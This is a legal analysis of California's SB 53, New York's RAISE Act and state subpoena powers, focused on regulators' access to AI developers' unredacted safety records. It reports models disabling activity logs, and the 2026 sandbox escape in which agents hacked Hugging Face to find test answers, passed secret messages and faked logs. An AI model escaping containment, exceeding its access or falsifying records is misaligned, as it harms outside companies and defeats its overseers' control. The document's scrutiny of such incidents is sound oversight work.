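Suppose the company in the earlier example uses half a sentence to report the four trials in which its model switched off its activity records. OES might want the full assessment, but SB 53 gives neither OES nor the attorney general a power to demand it, or to demand the staff's memo, the unredacted framework or access to the model.

A company that redacts a published document must keep the redacted text for five years, but the law does not specify who may read it during that time. The rule covers only redactions from published documents, so a company could delete the full assessment behind a confidential summary unless another law or a pending lawsuit required the company to keep it.

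Senator Scott Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to hire outside auditors and letting the attorney general request unredacted copies of their records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then commissioned a working group whose report recommended the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and empowering government to check their claims. SB 53 does much more to give companies that freedom than to help government check what they say. The attorney general can use a general subpoena power from another California statute, and the five-year rule preserves some text for him to subpoena, but OES has to rely on the company's cooperation.

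### How the bill changed in September 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to none. Lawmakers then amended the bill so heavily that it had to return to the committee on 11 September 2025, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to satisfy opponents.

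| Issue | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | All but one require actual harm |
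| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Who can adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The committee's staff still thought the new summaries were particularly important, because transparency reports cover only released models and the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment.

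Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected even to the confidential version. They called quarterly filing unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from OES. They also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, which it said would formalise what it and many other developers already did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

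There is a good case for keeping the assessments confidential, since a detailed account of how an internal model evades its monitoring could help an attacker. But this does not explain why OES should receive only a summary, because the legislature could have given OES the full assessments without making them public.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can give the attorney general a document that SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to request. The law bars a developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem.

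A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety staff who wrote the memo would qualify, but a product engineer who saw the model switch off its records while it was writing code might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but it is less likely to protect a report about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 does not protect outside testers hired as contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility in this way.

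The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

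### Penalties and false statements

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include:

- failing to publish or file a required document
- failing to report an incident
- making a prohibited false statement
- breaking the company's own framework

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, though employees can sue over retaliation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces no civil penalty under the law.

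The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each missed quarterly summary counts separately, a company that filed nothing for a year would risk $4 million in penalties, which is trivial for the largest companies. Google's maximum fine under the EU AI Act is about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times the $1 million maximum that California can seek for one violation. These companies probably worry more about the damage a suit could do to their reputations.

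Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should apply to a summary for OES. If the company told OES that its model had never interfered with monitoring, the memo would be strong evidence of a violation.

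A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive's sincere claim that a model was safe might fail the second condition if the executive had not read the test results. The exemption applies only to statements, so a company that breaks its own framework cannot use it as a defence, even if the mistake was honest.

### Which incidents count

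Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

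An incident can fall into the fourth category without causing injury or damage, but behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded. The company would therefore not have to report the four failures if it ran its 200 trials to find out whether the model would switch off its activity records. If the model switched them off while fixing software for an engineer, the company would have to decide whether this was deceptive and how much it revealed about catastrophic risk.

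The report to OES need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short and plain statement, and say whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from members of the public.

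OES can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead if the rule is at least as strict. A company that chooses to do so and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test of these definitions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

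The attack involved more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter from 15 attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). California's attorney general was not one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also entered four accounts on four other services, and that another company, Modal Labs, said the agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

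Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. KQED's account leaves out this category, describing the law as covering only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, contrary to what KQED's account suggests.

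In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation exclusion probably did not apply. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research answered much of that question in late August. According to Mission Local, their investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The attorneys general also quoted reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

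The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most difficult. Arnold and Llerena point out that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law targets. But the condition concerns the *risk* the behaviour demonstrates, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company and falsifying their records seem fairly good evidence of that risk, so OpenAI arguably had a duty to report.

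OES disagreed. On 10 August, before the METR and Redwood findings came out, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why faked logs fall outside the deception category. These two statements are the closest OES has come to public guidance on what developers must report. They do not bind a court, though a developer that relied on them would have a sympathetic case.

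Even if the incident qualified, the deadline would be uncertain, because the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident and SB 53 does not define discovery. Counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a report would have been due by 5 August. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that the company had earlier clues, and Mission Local reports that it had detected irregular activity in May. If discovery means understanding what has happened, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

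A report to OES might also have contained less information than OpenAI's public blog post. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received and how long the company took to notice. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose any of this. METR and Redwood learned more because OpenAI gave them access, but on its own terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

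### The other testing incidents

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that its models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal what they did. If so, the deception category does not apply, and no other category applies without death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model can therefore break into a company's systems without its developer having to report the incident to California.

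The public knows less about Meta's case and a May incident in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

An earlier test shows what the evaluation exclusion is for. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The escape was the purpose of the test, and requiring companies to report every success would discourage testing. It is less clear that the exclusion should cover the extra steps that nobody had asked for.

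### Complaints and investigations so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

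OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

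A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework had meant before the model's release, and a later clarification by the company would be weak evidence of that. To judge whether the model lacked autonomy, the attorney general would want the test results and the experts' reasoning, which SB 53 does not entitle him to see. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

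Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was creating an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office was then investigating sexualised images generated by xAI's chatbot Grok, which SB 53 does not cover.

By early September, Bonta had also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists the state laws he was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with, including consumer protection, data security and privacy law but not SB 53. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring, which requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement may be more useful to him than SB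 53, since OES has already concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report.

No suit under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards".

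The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when OES must begin publishing anonymised, aggregated annual reports on critical safety incidents and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither set of reports has to cover the summaries of internal-use assessments, so the public may not learn how many companies have filed one.

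## New York's RAISE Act and access to unredacted safety documents

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 required developers to show the state an unredacted safety document on request, but the version she signed on 27 March 2026 dropped that requirement.

Hochul had agreed on the change before she signed the first version. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon rewrite it through a "chapter amendment". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the whole text with one that closely follows California's SB 53. The main addition is an office in the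 Department of Financial Services (DFS) that can make rules.

The December text's 90-day delay before taking effect ended on 19 March. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the December text may have been in force for about a week. There is no sign that any official used it.

### What the amendment removed

| | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, plus a transparency report for each release |
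| Thresholds | More than 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Copies for the state | Redacted protocol, sent to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None, unless the DFS office makes a rule |
| Unredacted text | Available on request | No right of access |
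| How long the company keeps it | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |

The law firm Wiley says the amendment introduced the computing threshold. However, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version already had one, and the amendment only dropped the accompanying cost test.

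The protocol was a written plan for reducing the risk of critical harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, said the protocol and the framework are conceptually similar, but the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk.

Accounts differ on who could have read the unredacted protocol. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* names only the attorney general, while the *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. In both accounts, an official had to request it. Developers had to send only the redacted copy without being asked.

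This power covered the protocol, which describes what a company plans to do, but not necessarily a staff memo about what a model did. According to the *Guide*, a developer had to write a protocol before releasing a model to consumers in New York, so a company that never released a model could have argued that it owed the state no protocol for it. Under the amended Act, which explicitly covers internal use, the state gave up access to the unredacted protocol but gained regular summaries about models that the public may never see.

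### Redactions under the amended Act

The text published by the New York State Senate has the same redaction rule as SB 53. A developer must describe and justify what it removes from a published document, as far as secrecy and security allow.

Suppose a developer's framework contains two paragraphs about the software that monitors its internal models. The developer could redact them and add a note saying that they describe security controls an attacker could exploit. If even that note would help an attacker, the developer could make it vaguer. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and the Act does not provide for an official to compare the note with the redacted paragraphs.

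The company must keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not specify when this period begins, but it presumably runs from publication. A company that published a framework in January 2027 could then delete the full version in January 2032, even if it was still using the models that the framework covered. Under the December text, a company that sold a model for three years would have had to keep the protocol for eight years.

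The amended Act does not entitle DFS, the attorney general or anyone else to read the unredacted text that developers must retain. But a framework with unjustified redactions is arguably not a "compliant document", so the attorney general could sue over it and demand the original during the lawsuit. Other state laws, including Executive Law 63(12), also let the attorney general issue subpoenas before suing. The retention rule means that the company should still have the document when a subpoena arrives.

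### An office that can write rules

The DFS office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Gilman will oversee the Act's rollout.

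DIGIT can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the agency overseeing California's SB 53 has no such broad power. Under section 1429, DIGIT also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The section's three examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

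The last example could restore access to unredacted documents. Large developers already publish their frameworks, so requiring them to send DIGIT the same redacted text would achieve little. Moreover, the Act's permission to redact applies when a developer "publishes" a document, and sending one to a regulator in confidence is not publishing it. DIGIT could therefore argue that it may ask for the full version.

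A developer would probably answer that the legislature removed access to unredacted documents in March and that an agency cannot restore it by rule. It might add that "may consider" is weaker than "may require". DIGIT seems to have the stronger argument, because the same amendment that removed the old access right named the transmission of frameworks as something the office could pursue. But a rule for unredacted copies would have to address confidentiality. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's public-records law, but not frameworks, so DIGIT would have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

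DIGIT could also require more detail in the quarterly summaries or, after an incident, a full account of what went wrong. A power to enter offices or run tests would be much harder to describe as a "reporting or publication" requirement. The "kill switch" for AI that Hochul said the state could look into has the same problem and would probably need new legislation.

No proposed rule under the Act had become public by early December 2026. Until DIGIT adopts a rule, developers have to send it only what the Act lists.

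### DFS's powers over financial firms

DFS demands far more from the businesses it normally supervises. The state's financial laws let it examine them and issue subpoenas. No court has decided whether DFS can use these powers against an AI developer, but the laws' wording suggests that in most cases it cannot.

The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, not the Financial Services Law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The purpose of the Financial Services Law, as quoted in the reference article *New York State Department of Financial Services*, is to provide for the enforcement of "the insurance, banking and financial services laws". According to DFS guidance, the department's cybersecurity regulation likewise covers those who need a licence, registration or similar authorisation under the Banking, Insurance or Financial Services Law.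 An AI developer registers under a different law, so registering does not make it a financial firm.

The RAISE Act contains no subpoena, examination or inspection clause of its own, so DFS would have to rely on existing powers to demand a developer's internal memo. It could argue that section 1424 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", and that DIGIT is part of DFS and reports to its superintendent. If the superintendent's subpoena power covered every law that the department administers, DIGIT could use it to demand the memo. But section 1424 only preserves powers that already exist, and a developer that refused a DFS subpoena would have a good chance of winning in court.

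DIGIT has a firmer basis for demanding evidence when it seeks to fine a company over a disclosure statement. It must hold a hearing first, and New York's State Administrative Procedure Act generally lets the presiding officer issue subpoenas. The subpoenas could cover whether the company is a large frontier developer or gave a false address, but not the safety of its models.

DFS might also get some information through firms it does regulate. If a developer's group includes a licensed payments company, DFS can examine that company, including its use of the group's AI. DFS can also ask a bank what an AI supplier told the bank about a product. Neither route would reveal much about a research model that only the developer's engineers use.

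### Registration and fees

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). To register, they must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership or any other material information changes.

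A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. Each developer must also name three contacts to receive inquiries from DIGIT and other authorities. The Act does not expressly require the contacts to answer.

The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could try to use this phrase to ask for a list of the frontier models that a developer is training or using in New York. The request would be modest but very useful, because DIGIT can hardly ask about a model it doesn't know exists. The wording is broad, although a developer might object that the statement is meant to identify the company, not its products.

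DFS divides the cost of administering the Act among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. Because developers cover the cost, DIGIT doesn't have to compete with other agencies for the money, though developers may dispute their shares.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but requires developers to report within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report to DIGIT, and the 72 hours start when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

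The second trigger matters more than the number of hours because it prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. The 72 hours may already have started when its staff learned the facts. California's deadline runs from discovery, a term SB 53 does not define.

The 24-hour warning for imminent danger is the same as in California, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the warning does not replace the report to DIGIT. A first report made after three days may lack detail or contain mistakes, and the Act allows but does not require the developer to correct it later. This is probably why the legislature suggested a rule on post-incident information.

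DIGIT can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, as California can. A developer that chooses this option must still send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government.

### Who else can read the reports

DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It is unclear whether California's OES can share the summaries in this way.

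The Act does not limit sharing to bodies in New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. An official in a state with no frontier AI law could then learn about an internal model from New York's files.

The confidentiality rules appear to contain a drafting mistake. The Act exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public-records requests, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably reject this argument, because the Act also requires DIGIT to set up a confidential filing process for the summaries and to restrict access to them.

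From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, any changes to the Act that it recommends, and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. DIGIT could therefore describe trends in the internal-use summaries if it protected trade secrets and security. The Act does not require DIGIT to publish the report.

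### Who can penalise a developer

| Conduct | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a disclosure statement, or to correct false information in one | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Failing to pay a share of the costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| Failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or breaking the company's own framework | Attorney general, through a civil lawsuit | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

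Under the statute, a court can impose at most $1 million for a first violation, and it sets the amount according to severity. Davis Wright Tremaine incorrectly describes the attorney general's penalties as "starting at" $1 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had set the maximums at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Repeatedly failing to report can cost a company more in New York than in California because New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher. A company that missed four quarterly summaries could owe up to $10 million in New York if each counted as a separate violation, compared with $4 million in California. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

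The daily penalty is much smaller. A large developer that operated in New York for a year without filing a disclosure statement would owe DIGIT $365,000. Wiley thinks the attorney general could also sue over the missing statement. The statute supports this, because the daily penalty is "in addition to" any other penalty and the statement is a document the company must send to the state.

Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigations. It will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images.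 James was still hiring for the unit in November.

### A model used only inside the company

Under the Act, a large developer has four duties that apply even to a model it never releases. It must register, cover internal use in its framework, file summaries of its internal risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents.

The Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it more narrowly, as applying to developers that make their models available in the state, which would leave out purely internal models. But if engineers in a Manhattan office use an internal model, it is presumably operating partly in New York, even if the servers are in Oregon. If only the company's California staff built and use the model, the Act does not apply to it.

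Suppose the developer whose model switched off its activity records in four of 200 trials has a Manhattan office, where engineers begin using the model in January 2027. DIGIT would know who owns the company and whom to call, and it could read the published framework to learn how the company manages internal models in general. But it might not know that this model existed unless it had asked for a list of models.

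The first internal-use summary might arrive around the end of March. The company could ask for a slower schedule, as Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to consider, but DIGIT has to agree. California's law does not clearly give its office that veto. The summary should cover the assessment that included the 200 trials, however briefly, but the exclusion for evaluations means the company would not have to report the four failures as an incident.

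Suppose that on Monday 1 March the model switches off its record-keeping while fixing software for an engineer, and fills the gap with invented entries. By noon on Wednesday, the safety staff know enough to believe that the model deceived them in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report to DIGIT by noon on Saturday 6 March. If Wednesday also counted as the date of discovery under California law, the company would have until 18 March to report there.

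The report, like one filed in California, would contain only the basic facts. DIGIT's staff would probably want to know how long the records were off, what the model did in the meantime, and whether anyone had seen the behaviour before, and they could ask the company's named contact. The company could decline to answer, but if it answered with a materially false statement about the risk, the attorney general could sue.

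DIGIT could not order the company to hand over the staff's memo about the earlier trials, and it has no right to test the model. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that New York also announced a research centre at Binghamton University in November 2026 to test powerful AI systems. The RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give the centre access either. A new rule could require more information after future incidents but would probably come too late for this one.

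An employee might supply the memo instead. Spangler reports that in September James's office publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so the employee would have to rely on New York's general labour law. If no employee leaks the memo, DIGIT's best option would be to send the incident report and the summary to the attorney general, who could use them to justify a subpoena for the memo.

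## Subpoenas by state attorneys general under general law

General laws against fraud and unfair business practices let many state attorneys general demand an AI developer's internal documents without relying on an AI statute. They can issue an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, ordering the developer to produce documents or testimony before they file a lawsuit. In 2026, Alabama and California subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

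### The laws in New York, California and Texas

New York's Executive Law 63(12), enacted in 1956, lets the attorney general sue a business over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent fraud or illegality. She can also issue subpoenas while considering such a suit (clause quoted in *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens Inc v Lefkowitz*, Cetient). The law defines fraud to include deception, misrepresentation and concealment. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes its use against nursing homes, debt relief companies and businesses with little or no consumer contact. The law may therefore also reach a developer whose most capable model has no customers.

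General Business Law 349 bans deceptive business practices and has its own subpoena clause, but it covers only conduct aimed at consumers. New York often uses it together with Executive Law 63(12). In a brief published by Trellis (2021), the attorney general accused a pet shop, Shake A Paw, of deception under section 349 for selling sick puppies and misrepresenting where they came from. She also accused it of repeatedly breaking the state's Pet Lemon Law, and such breaches can count as illegal acts under 63(12).

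California's attorney general can investigate matters within the Department of Justice's jurisdiction because Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180* gives that power to the head of each state department. He can subpoena documents and testimony, send written questions, and inspect and copy records, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181*. The investigation usually concerns a suspected violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks almost any other law can count as "unlawful" under this one.

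Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the attorney general's consumer protection division can send a civil investigative demand to anyone it believes may have documents relevant to a "possible violation", even if the recipient is not the suspect (Justia, *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand*, 2025). The division could therefore send a demand to an outside evaluator that had tested a developer's model, or to the cloud company that hosted it.

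### From suspicion to contempt

None of the three states requires the attorney general to prove a violation before issuing a subpoena. In a 1961 decision, the California Supreme Court accepted that officials can investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure that a company is obeying the law.

| Stage | New York | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A possible suit over fraud, illegality or deception | A matter within the department's jurisdiction | A possible violation of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act |
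| Delivery | In the same way as a summons | In the same way as a summons | By hand, or by registered or certified mail |
| Company's objection | Ask the attorney general to withdraw or narrow the subpoena, then ask a court to quash it | Refuse, and make its case when the attorney general goes to court | Ask a court to change or cancel the demand within 20 days, or by the deadline for documents if that is sooner |
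| Enforcement | Court order, then contempt | Court order, then contempt | Court order, then contempt |

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1047* (unrelated to the California AI bill with the same number) requires a Texas demand to name the law under investigation, state the general subject and describe the classes of documents requested. The division can ask only for material that would be discoverable in a Texas lawsuit, according to FindLaw.

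Suppose the developer in the earlier example tells customers in Texas that its software records everything its models do. A former employee then tells the attorney general that a model switched off the software in four of 200 trials. The division could demand the trial records and the safety staff's memo. The developer would probably try to negotiate a later deadline or a shorter list of documents. If that failed, it could ask a court to cancel the demand, perhaps arguing that the trials had nothing to do with what it sold in Texas.

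If the company did nothing, the division could petition a court in any Texas county where the company does business. Deliberately hiding or destroying the memo would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of a $5,000 fine and a year in jail, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.62*.

A company risks little by refusing an attorney general's subpoena until a judge gets involved. Even when a New York court enforces the subpoena, it can add only $50 in costs and a $50 penalty, plus any damages. By contrast, the EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request for information.

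Contempt is a more serious threat, mainly because a court can jail a company's officers. In the 1961 California case, a trial court had fined a company called Rocklite $500 for refusing to produce documents and ordered its officers jailed until it produced them.

### Demands about chatbots

Many state investigations of AI companies have concerned products that the public already uses. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. He was investigating whether they had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. California opened an investigation of xAI's Grok in January 2026, and within days sent the company a letter demanding that it stop producing sexualised images of real people.

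In April 2026, Florida subpoenaed OpenAI for information about how it handles users' threats to harm themselves or others. GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats* reports that the state was conducting parallel civil and criminal investigations. On 1 June, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It accused them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

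A larger group of states served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June. The coalition consists of 42 attorneys general, according to Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, and ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names New York and Colorado among its leaders. The states asked about advertising, health data, children and older users, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. They also asked about "deep learning models", according to a list from the Wall Street Journal quoted in Goddard (2026), *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*.

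That subpoena may have covered more than products already on sale. Hoodline (2026) reports that investigators also wanted material from testing and safety teams, and product road maps, which describe unreleased products. An investigation of ChatGPT could therefore turn up information about its successors.

OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the states. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing it over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It is not clear how much the June subpoena contributed to those suits.

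### Alabama's demand for an unreleased model

After the Hugging Face break-in, states began asking OpenAI directly about its internal work. Alabama and 14 other states wrote to the company in early August. According to Shopifreaks' *Alabama attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over the cybersecurity model* (2026), the states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. Alabama subpoenaed the company three weeks later.

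The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's deceptive trade practices law. The seventh of its 16 requests is for all materials about the "pre-release AI model" that OpenAI mentioned in its blog post on the incident. Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026) describes this model as an unreleased successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

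Other requests go well beyond the break-in. Alabama asked OpenAI to:

- name every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and produce the related documents
- produce all documents about other incidents in which its models entered systems without permission
- hand over any notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself
- produce its policies for keeping evaluations safe, and any complaints that it lacked them

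If Alabama sent the same subpoena to the developer in the earlier example, the request about employees' concerns would probably cover the staff's memo on the four failed trials, even if the attorney general did not know the memo existed.

The subpoena covers everything in OpenAI's possession or control, wherever the company keeps it. OpenAI can black out text only if a legal privilege protects it, such as attorney-client privilege. It must list what it withholds and why. Unlike SB 53, Alabama's instructions make no exception for trade secrets or security details. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why.

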